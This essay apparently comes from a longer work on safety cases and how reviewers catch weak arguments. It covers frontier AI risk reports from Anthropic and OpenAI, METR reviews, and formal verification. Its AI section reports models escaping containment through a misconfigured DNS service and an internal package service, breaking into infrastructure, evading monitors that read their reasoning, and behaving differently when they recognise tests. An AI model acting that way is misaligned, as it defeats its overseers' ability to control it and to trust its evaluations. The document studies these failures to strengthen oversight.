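Philipp could list what his agents had proved because he was responsible for a known set of programs with written standards. Companies that train frontier models have no complete specification, and they want to claim that a system used by millions of people will not contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published arguments of this kind, so readers can see how they get from the tests they can run to the claims they want to make.

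### Starting from the harm

Anthropic released its first such report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

Bowman (2025) explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had planned a different case, with separate arguments that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of committing any, and that staff would notice and stop an attempt. The first argument looked dubious because current models can already do a fair amount of harm if nobody monitors them. The second nearly worked, but the team couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in a conversation makes the model depart from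 its usual behaviour. The third needed monitoring infrastructure that, in Bowman's view, no frontier developer had fully in place.

The team instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Then it asked "what evidence do we have that bears on how worried we should be". This produced a few dozen small claims, which the team combined into a separate argument for each pathway.

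The team named the harms before asking what evidence was available, which made it less likely to choose properties because they could be checked. A pathway with little evidence therefore stayed on the list, where a reader could see the gap. Working in this order also led the team to discover that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered for two or three pathways. The team also found that an interpretability method, a way of examining a model's internal workings, could greatly strengthen part of the argument, though it had not been a priority. A team that started with its existing tests would have had little reason to look at either.

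Bowman avoids calling the result a safety case because, in other industries, the term suggests rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics. The word "sabotage" narrows the claim further by excluding sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) and help with weapons, which need different tests. Most of the six months' work went into asking who would see strange behaviour, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond, none of which produces a benchmark score.

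### From test results to a risk rating

Anthropic has since published longer reports. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers newer models, including one that only Anthropic staff could use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company protects against its models from training to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the report in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

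The last column of the table gives the premise each argument needs to get from the tests to the top claim. Anthropic states its premises, while OpenAI's is inferred from the design.

| Argument | Top claim | Properties tested | Premise that joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | The risk of catastrophic sabotage is "very low but not negligible" | Behaviour in alignment tests, skill at sabotage, ability to hide reasoning | The model could not have undermined the tests |
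| Anthropic, August | The risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low | Behaviour in alignment tests, performance of internal monitoring | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| OpenAI, November | If one layer of protection fails, another prevents or limits the harm, or alerts staff | Resistance of the containment to attack, speed of shutdown, behaviour before internal use | The layers do not all fail together, and staff respond in time |

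Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately evade the checks the company uses to assess and restrain it. Clean test results and logs are good evidence that models behave well if they lack this ability, but a dangerous model that had it could produce the same results, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Several of the report's eight claims depend on the claim that models lack covert capabilities, which is much harder to test than whether a model refuses a harmful request. The first limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that this claim may be wrong.

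Another of the eight claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the pathways Anthropic lists cover the risk well enough. No test could establish this. The claim rests on the judgement of the people who drew up the list, as the dosing team's coverage figure rested on the team's list of hazards. Elsewhere Anthropic is cautious, saying only that catastrophic harm from an unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

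METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has examined some of these premises. It agreed with Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" rating for Opus 4.6, but found that several subclaims needed more analysis and experiments to support them. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. This evidence has the advantage of coming from actual use, but a few weeks can reveal little about rare events, and some of the harms in question, such as a hidden flaw in another organisation's code, might not come to light for years.

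METR's review of the August argument was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions. Reviewers who see only a finished argument can check its reasoning, but they can't tell which tests the developer considered and dropped.

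### Scores that outlive their usefulness

Anthropic also assesses whether its models could automate research and thereby speed up technical progress dangerously. In February it rated this risk very low, based partly on tests of models on long software tasks. It also hoped to develop new methods, "especially as current methods saturate". A test saturates when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the best of these tests had saturated by August, and Anthropic rated the risk as low, with less confidence than before.

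A software task has a clear score, but the hazard is that AI accelerates research as a whole, which depends on much more than individual tasks. Anthropic's threshold in August was twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and objects to Anthropic's decision that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. METR's estimate is much closer to the hazard than a task score is, but its range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it can't establish whether Mythos 5.2 crossed it.

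Mowshowitz also questions the tests for biological weapons. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on a research problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The problem was presumably a stand-in for designing a weapon, which nobody could responsibly ask the teams to do. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but he wants to know what score would have changed the decision. Unless someone sets that score in advance, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the claim.

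Safety claims can also end up broader than the tests behind them by accident. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about an earlier model called Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and corrected it three days later. The correction made clear that red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. It also limited some statements about risk to failures like those found in Mythos Preview. The original wording made the same mistake as calling a classifier robust because its label does not change near certain photographs. Readers can see that Anthropic fixed it because the company keeps a public list of corrections.

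The August report contained a larger correction. According to the commentary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk that models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. In February, Anthropic had listed real-time classifiers among its protections and described a programme that pays outsiders to find ways past them, but evidence that classifiers resist attack does not show that they are running everywhere they should be.

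### Containment, and what replaces it

OpenAI divides its protections into four layers. It trains the model to behave as intended, restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach, uses classifiers to block dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what gets past them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says research does not yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. While a model is in training, the company therefore depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It openly bases this part of its argument on the properties it can better establish.

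Here the checkable property also matters, because a model with no route to the internet can't attack other people's computers. OpenAI keeps testing the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop takes effect on the computers that generate the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. Output also stops if the control system goes down.

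The time a shutdown switch takes, in seconds, is easy to measure and report, but it covers only the last step of a response. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. If most of that time was spent deciding what to do, a faster switch would have helped very little. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Nobody has to make that decision in such cases any more, but someone still does when misbehaviour is harder to recognise.

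Containment can also fail through an approved route. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models wrote files to an internal service that supplies software packages, to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They also used the service to reach the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

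The case for using several safety layers depends on whether they fail independently. Two layers that each stop 90% of harmful actions let through 1 in 100 if they fail independently, but 1 in 10 if the same actions defeat both. A model clever enough to escape its containment may also be better than most at avoiding a monitor, so the true figure could be closer to 1 in 10.

OpenAI relaxes the containment once employees start using a model for their work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. From this point the argument relies more on alignment, as well as on classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of employees' coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave. The argument can therefore no longer rely on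 containment, the easiest property to establish, just when the model gains direct access to the company's systems, and it has to depend more on tests of behaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

Those tests help only if a model behaves the same way in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

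Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If a test passes every safe model and catches 90% of unsafe ones, a pass raises the reviewer's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to about 91%. But if an unsafe model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, it passes in those cases and in a tenth of the remaining 20%, or 82% of the time altogether. A pass then raises the reviewer's confidence to only about 55%. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the model recognises it by the same clues each time.

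A model may be more careful when a situation looks like a test even if it has no hidden plan, much as drivers slow down behind a police car. Developers can count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this count is itself a proxy for awareness, since a model that noticed and wrote nothing would look less aware. The increase in signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore a reason to trust its test results less, but it doesn't measure how much less.

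Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The test instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Tests like these can fail to predict harm, and they can also cause it.

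Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering material to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident, so the company's July announcement of three was accurate but incomplete. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic scan that flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

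Developers can make tests look more like real use, as OpenAI does when it replays coding sessions. They can also monitor real use, which avoids artificial tests but detects harm only after the model has had a chance to cause it.

### The objection from safety engineering

In a March 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues argue that work on safety cases for frontier AI starts too late, because it presents a system as safe on the grounds that its developer cannot find problems with it when it is ready for release. Aircraft engineers test their engines, for example by studying what happens when a bird hits one, but these tests are one step among many. In the critique's account, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

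One proposal is for a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. It would cover choices such as whether to change the training to limit what a model learns about weapons, or whether to build a more capable kind of model whose reasoning is harder for people to read. A developer with a finished model can only choose among the tests that the model allows, but one that starts earlier can sometimes make an important property easier to check, for example by keeping the model's reasoning readable. OpenAI now assesses during training how easily people can monitor a model.

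Feakins and colleagues also question the reason developers give for using safety cases, which is that other industries have used them successfully. If frontier developers adopt none of the methods behind that success, the record of nuclear power or aviation does not support what they are doing. Ryan Greenblatt believes that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues similarly reply that, in established practice, the point of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

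Their targets are mostly research papers and templates, so the objection applies less well to the company reports, which describe monitoring and security as well as tests. Developers have also moved somewhat closer to their position. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Nobody can yet calculate how a change in training will affect a model's conduct, the way engineers can often calculate how a thicker turbine blade will behave, so even a safety case begun on the first day would have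 to rely heavily on tests.

### Proofs about effects in the world

None of the arguments so far rests its top claim on a proof about a model's behaviour. Some researchers think they should. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed running powerful AI systems only with a proof that they meet human requirements. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. People could therefore use an untrusted AI system to search for the proof and a small, simple program that they trust to check it. As AI improves, finding proofs gets easier, without any change to the checker.

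David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a matter of probability. One could write it as

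P(φ | π, M) ≥ 1 − δ for every M in a chosen set,

where φ is the statement that the effects are acceptable, π is the AI system, M is a world model and δ is the largest risk that people will accept.

In requirements engineering terms, M serves as the domain assumption W, and φ is a version of the requirement R. The framework therefore requires a proof about the harm itself, whereas most of the proofs in earlier sections cover only the machine's specification S. Dalrymple and his co-authors are proposing a remedy, at least in theory, for choosing safety properties because they can be checked.

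In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols and can't guarantee anything about the physical world. He argued that nobody has an adequate model for the threats that worry people most, or the data to put into one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer at Anthropic who has long worked on software-testing tools, has also argued that the properties that matter concern the world and are hard to state formally.

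An engineer could prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never produces a sequence from a given list of dangerous ones. The real requirement is that it never produces anything that could start an epidemic. Stating that formally would require a theory that predicts from a sequence how an organism will spread and what it will do to human bodies. Without that theory, the engineer will prove the property about the list. The proof would be useful, but the list would be a proxy and would not include newly designed pathogens.

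Defenders of the framework reply that critics are attacking a stronger proposal than the actual one. They promise a guarantee relative to a stated model, not certainty about the world. Other people can inspect and challenge that model, and the guarantee applies to a particular system with a defined job. They add that all engineering relies on models in this way, including bridge design, and that tests also depend on assumptions about the world, which teams often leave unstated.

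This reply works better for the 2024 framework than for the 2023 paper, whose subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general abilities like a person's). A reader could reasonably take that as a promise covering the whole problem.

A world model also only has to include everything that could happen, not predict exactly what will. To prove that a warehouse robot will not hit anyone, an engineer can assume that a person may move in any direction at up to, say, three metres per second, and show that the robot always stops in time. She does not need a theory of where people choose to walk. This is a strong answer for machines that share a space with people, but it works badly for a system that talks to them. If the model allows that a person might do anything after reading a reply, no reply is provably safe. Ruling out some of those reactions would require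 the theory of human behaviour that Dickson says nobody has.

### The crux in 2026

In 2026, support for formal proof is strongest for narrow properties. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth among the ten priorities participants considered most important. The aim is to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as a model sending data out without permission. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents and could benefit from this recommendation.

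These are properties of machines and networks, so they avoid most of Dickson's objection. "Output stops within 35 seconds of an order" and "no packet leaves this network" can be stated formally, and both directly concern hazards OpenAI has already encountered. OpenAI supports its claim of containment by having its own models try to break out. A proof covering every route out of the network could be considerably stronger evidence than a series of failed attacks, but whoever defines the routes would still have to think of the DNS service and the package service.

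Tegmark and Omohundro were right that AI would reduce the work needed for proofs. Philipp's example suggests this, since six hours of supervision replaced six weeks of work. The two sides can agree on this and still disagree on the central question of whether easier proofs also make relevant specifications easier to write, or only increase the number of easy ones.

Faster proofs offer some hope. When a proof takes minutes, a team can try a specification, see what it fails to rule out and write a better one. Few teams can do this when each attempt takes months. In one experiment, models also wrote stronger specifications when their training rewarded strength as well as acceptance by the verifier. But the researchers could compare each specification with a reference, and nobody has a reference specification for "does not manipulate people".

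The record so far also partly supports the critics. Philipp's agents proved more than 49,000 statements but still left the correctness of FrodoKEM to tests, and the automatic proofs for Rust succeeded mostly in the functions with the least obvious risk. In both cases, the automated proofs first covered properties that already had a standard form. Making proofs easier to produce should directly help with containment and shutdown, where the relevant property concerns the machine, but the difficulty of producing proofs was never the main obstacle for manipulation or for getting the dose right on a hospital ward.

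## How reviewers can detect the substitution

Someone other than the developer usually has to accept a safety case before a system goes into use. A hospital reviewer reading the dosing assistant's case therefore has a chance to notice that the team claimed something other than what it proved. But reviewers have missed obvious faults in real safety cases, sometimes because they too checked whatever was easiest to check.

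### Two readers of the same argument

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues describe how two of them separately read three published safety cases and marked reasoning they thought was faulty. The two then compared notes and agreed on a final list for each case. The column for faults that both readers found is calculated from the paper's other figures.

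| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Controlling air traffic across all European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Some of the disagreement is only about counting. In the first case, 15 of the 29 faults came from one recurring bad inference. Reader B marked it every time, while reader A marked it a few times and then ignored it. But the final list also contains 13 faults of other kinds, and none of them was on both readers' lists.

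The most common fault in that case was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, one claim in the case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Only one of the four reasons given for this claim concerned validity. The other three were that somebody had specified parts of the training. It is easier to confirm that a training plan exists than that it works, so this looks much like the substitution a reviewer needs to catch.

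Two separate readings also allow a rough estimate of how many faults both readers missed. In the airspace case, reader B found 4 of reader A's 10 faults, or 40%. If B was equally good at finding the rest, B's 8 faults were about 40% of the total, which would be about 20. The two readers found 14 between them, so they would have missed about six. The real number could well be higher, because some faults are hard for everybody to see. A hospital could make the same estimate by having two people review a case separately before they discuss it.

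Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure consistency, and their study had only two readers. They also had no independent list of the real faults, so the study can't show which reader was more accurate.

### A safety case that passed

In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

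The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's summary, 40% of the hazards were still marked "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". The same source records that the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft failed to read the manufacturer's reports carefully, failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser, and then signed off the work.

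A reader could have found this problem without training in logic by counting the hazards, 70% of which had no settled status. Haddon-Cave also criticised the assumption, made before the analysis was done, that the aircraft was safe, and audits that looked only at process. It is far easier for an auditor to confirm that a team held its meetings and filled in its forms than to find out whether fuel can reach a hot pipe.

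The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that raises people's confidence even though it could not have revealed a problem. For example, an audit of meetings and forms cannot reveal a fuel leak, and the proof about the dosing assistant's JSON cannot reveal wrong doses.

### Language models as reviewers

Automating reviews is attractive because safety cases can be very long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages with nearly 400 supporting documents. They had four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review four safety and security cases. Each model judged each case on four criteria, such as whether a reader could follow the argument. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each review five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

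The models' average scores looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect), but the models did not agree on which cases deserved which scores. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 9 of the 12 results were below zero. The models also sometimes referred to parts of a case that did not exist.

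One of the cases, for a pump that gives patients painkillers, included the claim that overinfusion (giving too much of the drug) "is mitigated", with no argument or evidence. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested adding pump tests or clinical data. That is useful, but missing support is the easiest kind of gap to see. If the pump's developers had put a proof about message formats under the claim, the argument's structure would have been complete, but the proof would not have addressed overinfusion. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) finds a similar weakness in earlier review tools, which mostly check an argument's structure and give limited help with its content and evidence.

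Today's models are much stronger than the four in this trial and would probably invent fewer problems. It is harder to tell how many real problems they find. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had no answer key, because companies keep their safety cases confidential. One person rated all the reviews for usefulness and accuracy.

Experts don't necessarily agree about what makes a good objection either. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed ratings of 171 defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. An AI system had written them for two real safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where it was and why it mattered. Their ratings for the cruise control case agreed moderately well on where the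 problem was, but their ratings on why it mattered matched for 42 of 75 defeaters, which is no better than chance.

That result understates how much the experts agreed. Both gave most of the defeaters the top rating, so they would often have matched by chance, and the measure discounts agreement expected by chance. Still, a reviewer looking for a substitution has to judge why a gap matters, and the experts agreed least on that question. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on the ratings the experts agreed on. It could make such ratings more consistent, but it would also repeat any mistake both experts made.

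### List the hazards before reading the claims

A reviewer who starts with the safety case sees the system through the team's own choice of properties. She can avoid this by following one dose from the photograph to the patient and writing down what could go wrong at each step, before looking in the safety case for a claim that addresses each hazard.

| Hazard on the reviewer's list | Proved property that addresses it |
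|---|---|
| The screen keeps showing the previous patient's dose | Every output is valid JSON with the required fields |
| Slight camera noise changes the drug name | The classifier is locally robust at the reference photographs |
| Two tablets look alike, or the marking has worn off | None |
| The dose ignores the patient's failing kidneys | None |
| The model means micrograms but fills in the field for milligrams | None |
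| The nurse has the wrong patient's record open | None |
| The nurse gives a dose she would have questioned if a colleague had suggested it | None |

The reviewer then starts from each claim and asks which hazard it addresses. A claim without a hazard may be padding, or the reviewer may have missed the hazard. For example, she might not know that the dispensing software keeps the old dose on the screen when it can't read a message. She could find out by asking why the team proved that the messages are valid JSON.

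Entries should stay on the list even if they later seem irrelevant. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires British military projects to close and mark such hazards rather than delete them, so a later reader can see what the team once worried about.

A team can also shorten its list of hazards by defining harm narrowly. Feakins and colleagues note that one influential framework for frontier AI counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, and they ask who should decide which hazards to include. If the dosing team counted only deaths, its safety case would leave out a patient who spent a week in intensive care. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed the 210 AI safety benchmarks, recommend involving outsiders who may know of harms that developers can't see. On a ward, these would be nurses, pharmacists and patients.

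A list cannot show that it is complete. Greenwell and colleagues give the example of a team arguing that it has found all the credible hazards because there is no evidence of others. That argument is a fallacy unless somebody has searched thoroughly, so the reviewer should ask how the team searched and who took part.

### Grant every proof and look for an accident

When matching hazards to claims, a reviewer may accept a claim that only sounds relevant. "Image recognition: verified" seems to cover the look-alike tablets, but the property that was actually verified does not. The reviewer can test the match by assuming that every verified property holds, then trying to describe an accident that could still happen.

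For the dosing assistant, a reviewer can find a case in a few minutes where both proofs hold and the patient still gets the wrong dose. A nurse takes a clear photograph, the classifier names the right drug, and the model writes valid JSON. The patient's kidneys began to fail last week, but only a doctor's free-text note mentions it. The model recommends 50 mg and the nurse gives it, but the patient should have had 5 mg.

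Gleirscher and Kugele note that engineers need an argument that the specification rules out the relevant hazards. A verifier does not supply this argument. The reviewer looks for a counterexample to it, much as a verifier searches for an input that breaks a property. The counterexample is a story in which the system meets its specification and an accident still happens.

This test also works for arguments about people and procedures. In the European airspace case, the argument was that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be. Both of Greenwell's readers objected that this left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The same test could have exposed the problem with the Wi-Fi handshake, since the attack worked without contradicting either security proof.

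The story has to be credible, or a reviewer could reject any system by imagining a long enough chain of bad luck. A reasonable rule is that people who work on the ward should recognise each step as something that happens there. If nobody can think of such a story, the reviewer has learned only a little, because the result depends on how well she and her colleagues know the ward.

### Run the checks on a version known to be unsafe

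Even if a team can't quantify the likelihood ratio, a reviewer can ask it to try the check on a version of the system that everyone agrees is unsafe. The team could, for instance, delete the kidney results from every patient's record before the language model reads it. Some of the resulting doses would be dangerous, but both proofs would still hold, because every output would be valid JSON and the pill classifier would be as robust as before.

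Suppose the team also has 300 old prescriptions for which a pharmacist lowered the dose because of the patient's kidneys. The damaged version should get most of these wrong. If the normal version gets them right, the reviewer has some evidence that it takes kidneys into account. This test applies the idea behind seeding faults in a program to test its specification, but to the whole system.

If a check passes an unsafe version, that is decisive evidence against it, at least for the hazard in question. Rejecting an unsafe version is weaker evidence that the check works, because a version with no kidney results at all is much easier to catch than one that overlooks an occasional note. Even a check that separates good versions from bad ones may be a poor guide to how much harm each would do. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve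 the harm.

### Ask how the team chose its properties

A reviewer should find out who chose the properties and when, and which ones the team dropped or weakened. Suppose the dosing team first required that the recommended dose never rise as kidney function gets worse. Tests found a patient for whom it did. The release date was close, so somebody replaced the requirement with a rule that every dose must lie between 0 and 5,000 mg, which a simple filter can guarantee. The safety case now lists "dose limits: verified". A reviewer who sees only the final version can't tell that the team knows of a case where the assistant raises the dose as kidney function gets worse.

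*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) describes this choice in software security. When a proof fails, a company can fix everything the proof caught or weaken the specification until the proof passes. Weakening the specification under pressure is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement. Sistany recommends that companies review changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code, and start doing so before the first deadline.

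The reviewer can therefore ask for the specification's edit history. She should look for conditions that now cover fewer inputs, requirements that now allow more outputs, a smaller ε, new assumptions, and code the team has excluded from verification. Philipp's AI agents made the last two kinds of change in their security software. Some of these changes are right. For example, the rule about kidneys is wrong for certain drugs, and a team that discovers this should relax it, record the reason, and have somebody outside the project approve the change.

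The same question applies to properties that were left out of the specification. In the Swiss waste case, a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues thought the argument should also have mentioned the scenarios the panel rejected and explained why it rejected them.

Teams may respond by trying fewer properties, since a property that nobody tried can't appear on a list of failures. Sistany discusses the equivalent problem with security flaws: if a company's legal duty begins when it learns of a flaw, the company has a reason not to look for flaws. One solution is a record that the company can't edit. American federal agencies report their known flaws through an automatic dashboard, so others can notice when an agency looks less often. A hospital could similarly require that the verifier send it a log of every run. The team could still try only easy properties,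 but the hospital would be able to see this in the log.

### Treat assumptions as claims

In a presentation on safety cases, Kelly (2011) recommends that developers state and argue for the assumptions and judgements behind their evidence. Teams often put assumptions in an introductory list that nobody has to defend. A reviewer can move each item into the argument and ask what supports it.

To check what the robustness proof covers, someone could take 100 photographs on the ward and measure how far each is from the nearest reference photograph. If none lies within ε, which seems likely given the measurements on handwritten digits, the proof covers no photograph that matters. To test whether records are up to date, the hospital could compare a sample with the laboratory's latest results. If the team relies on pharmacists to catch wrong doses, it could count how many known errors pharmacists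 stopped in the past year and how many reached a patient.

Greenwell and colleagues include a related fault, oversimplification, in their list of 33 fallacies. It means citing results from a model of a system without showing that the model matches the system. This is the weak point in a proof about a simulated drone or patient.

Some assumptions are missing from the list because nobody noticed making them. The reviewer can find some of these by asking what would have to be true to prevent the accident in each story. For example, the overdose can't happen in the way she described if doctors always enter kidney failure in the structured part of the record, and the team can now check whether they do.

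### Compare the properties with past incidents

In November 2004, while the Nimrod safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. According to the summary of the Nimrod review, this should have been a "wake up call". A reviewer who read incident reports alongside the safety case would have had a specific reason to ask about hot ducts and fuel.

At the hospital, she could check whether either proved property would have prevented any of the last 200 reported medication errors. Probably neither would have, because people on a ward do not write JSON and do not usually misread a tablet because of camera noise. This would be strong evidence that the proofs do not address the familiar hazards.

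Old records can't show that the proofs are useless, because they don't include failures that only the new system makes possible, such as an old dose remaining on the screen. Those failures would appear only in records from the assistant itself, which take time to build up. With the invented rates from earlier, 10,000 prescriptions would produce an average of 4 harms from missed patient context and 1.4 from over-reliance. Even if staff reported every harm, the chance of seeing none would be 2% for missed context and 25% for over-reliance. In practice staff would miss some, because a nurse who trusts a wrong dose has no reason to report it.

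### Writing down the step from proof to claim

A reviewer's doubts are more useful if the safety case has a place for them. In Assurance 2.0, the method in which Bloomfield and Rushby separate "something measured" from "something useful", replacing one claim with another is a distinct type of argument called substitution. The team may use it if they supply a supporting claim, called a side-claim, that justifies the replacement. The side-claim needs support of its own.

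To conclude from the robustness proof that the classifier identifies tablets correctly on the ward, the team would need a side-claim such as "photographs taken on the ward lie within ε of a reference photograph of the same tablet, and the classifier labels every reference photograph correctly". A nurse could object to the first half of that side-claim, but she would have no specific statement to dispute if the safety case moved straight from the proof to "the classifier is reliable".

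Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, organises the case around doubts, called defeaters. A team writes down every defeater it can think of, then tries to eliminate each one with evidence or further argument. The method distinguishes three kinds of defeater.

| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | Example for the pill classifier |
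|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The classifier confuses two white tablets on the ward |
| Undermining | The evidence | The team verified last month's version of the network |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Ward photographs lie outside the regions the proof covers |

When a team checks an easy property in place of a relevant one, the problem usually shows up as an undercutting defeater, meaning that the evidence is sound and the claim might even be true, but the evidence does not support the claim. Rechecking the proof resolves only undermining defeaters, which are doubts about the evidence itself, so a team can keep improving its proof without addressing the objection. The defeater about ward photographs stays open until the team finds better evidence or narrows its claim.

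Goodenough and his co-authors express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as five out of seven. The total depends on what people thought of, so this figure has the same weakness as "eleven out of eleven properties verified". A team could write ten easy defeaters and eliminate them all. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite NASA researcher Mallory Graydon's warning that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis, partly because people have begun to use "defeater" for hazards and failures as well as flaws in reasoning. The reviewer still needs her own list of hazards.

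### Evidence for the tests

None of these studies compared reviewers who used one of the six tests with reviewers who did not. The existing support is mostly indirect.

| Test | Support so far |
|---|---|
| List the hazards first | Long practice in safety engineering |
| Grant every proof and look for an accident | Reasoning, and known failures in which every proof held |
| Run the checks on an unsafe version | Experiments that seeded faults in programs and specifications, but not in whole safety cases |
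| Ask how the team chose its properties | Reasoning, and a few cases such as Philipp's, in which review exposed a weakened proof |
| Treat assumptions as claims | Reasoning, and measurements showing that particular assumptions were false |
| Compare with past incidents | Hindsight about accidents such as the Nimrod fire |

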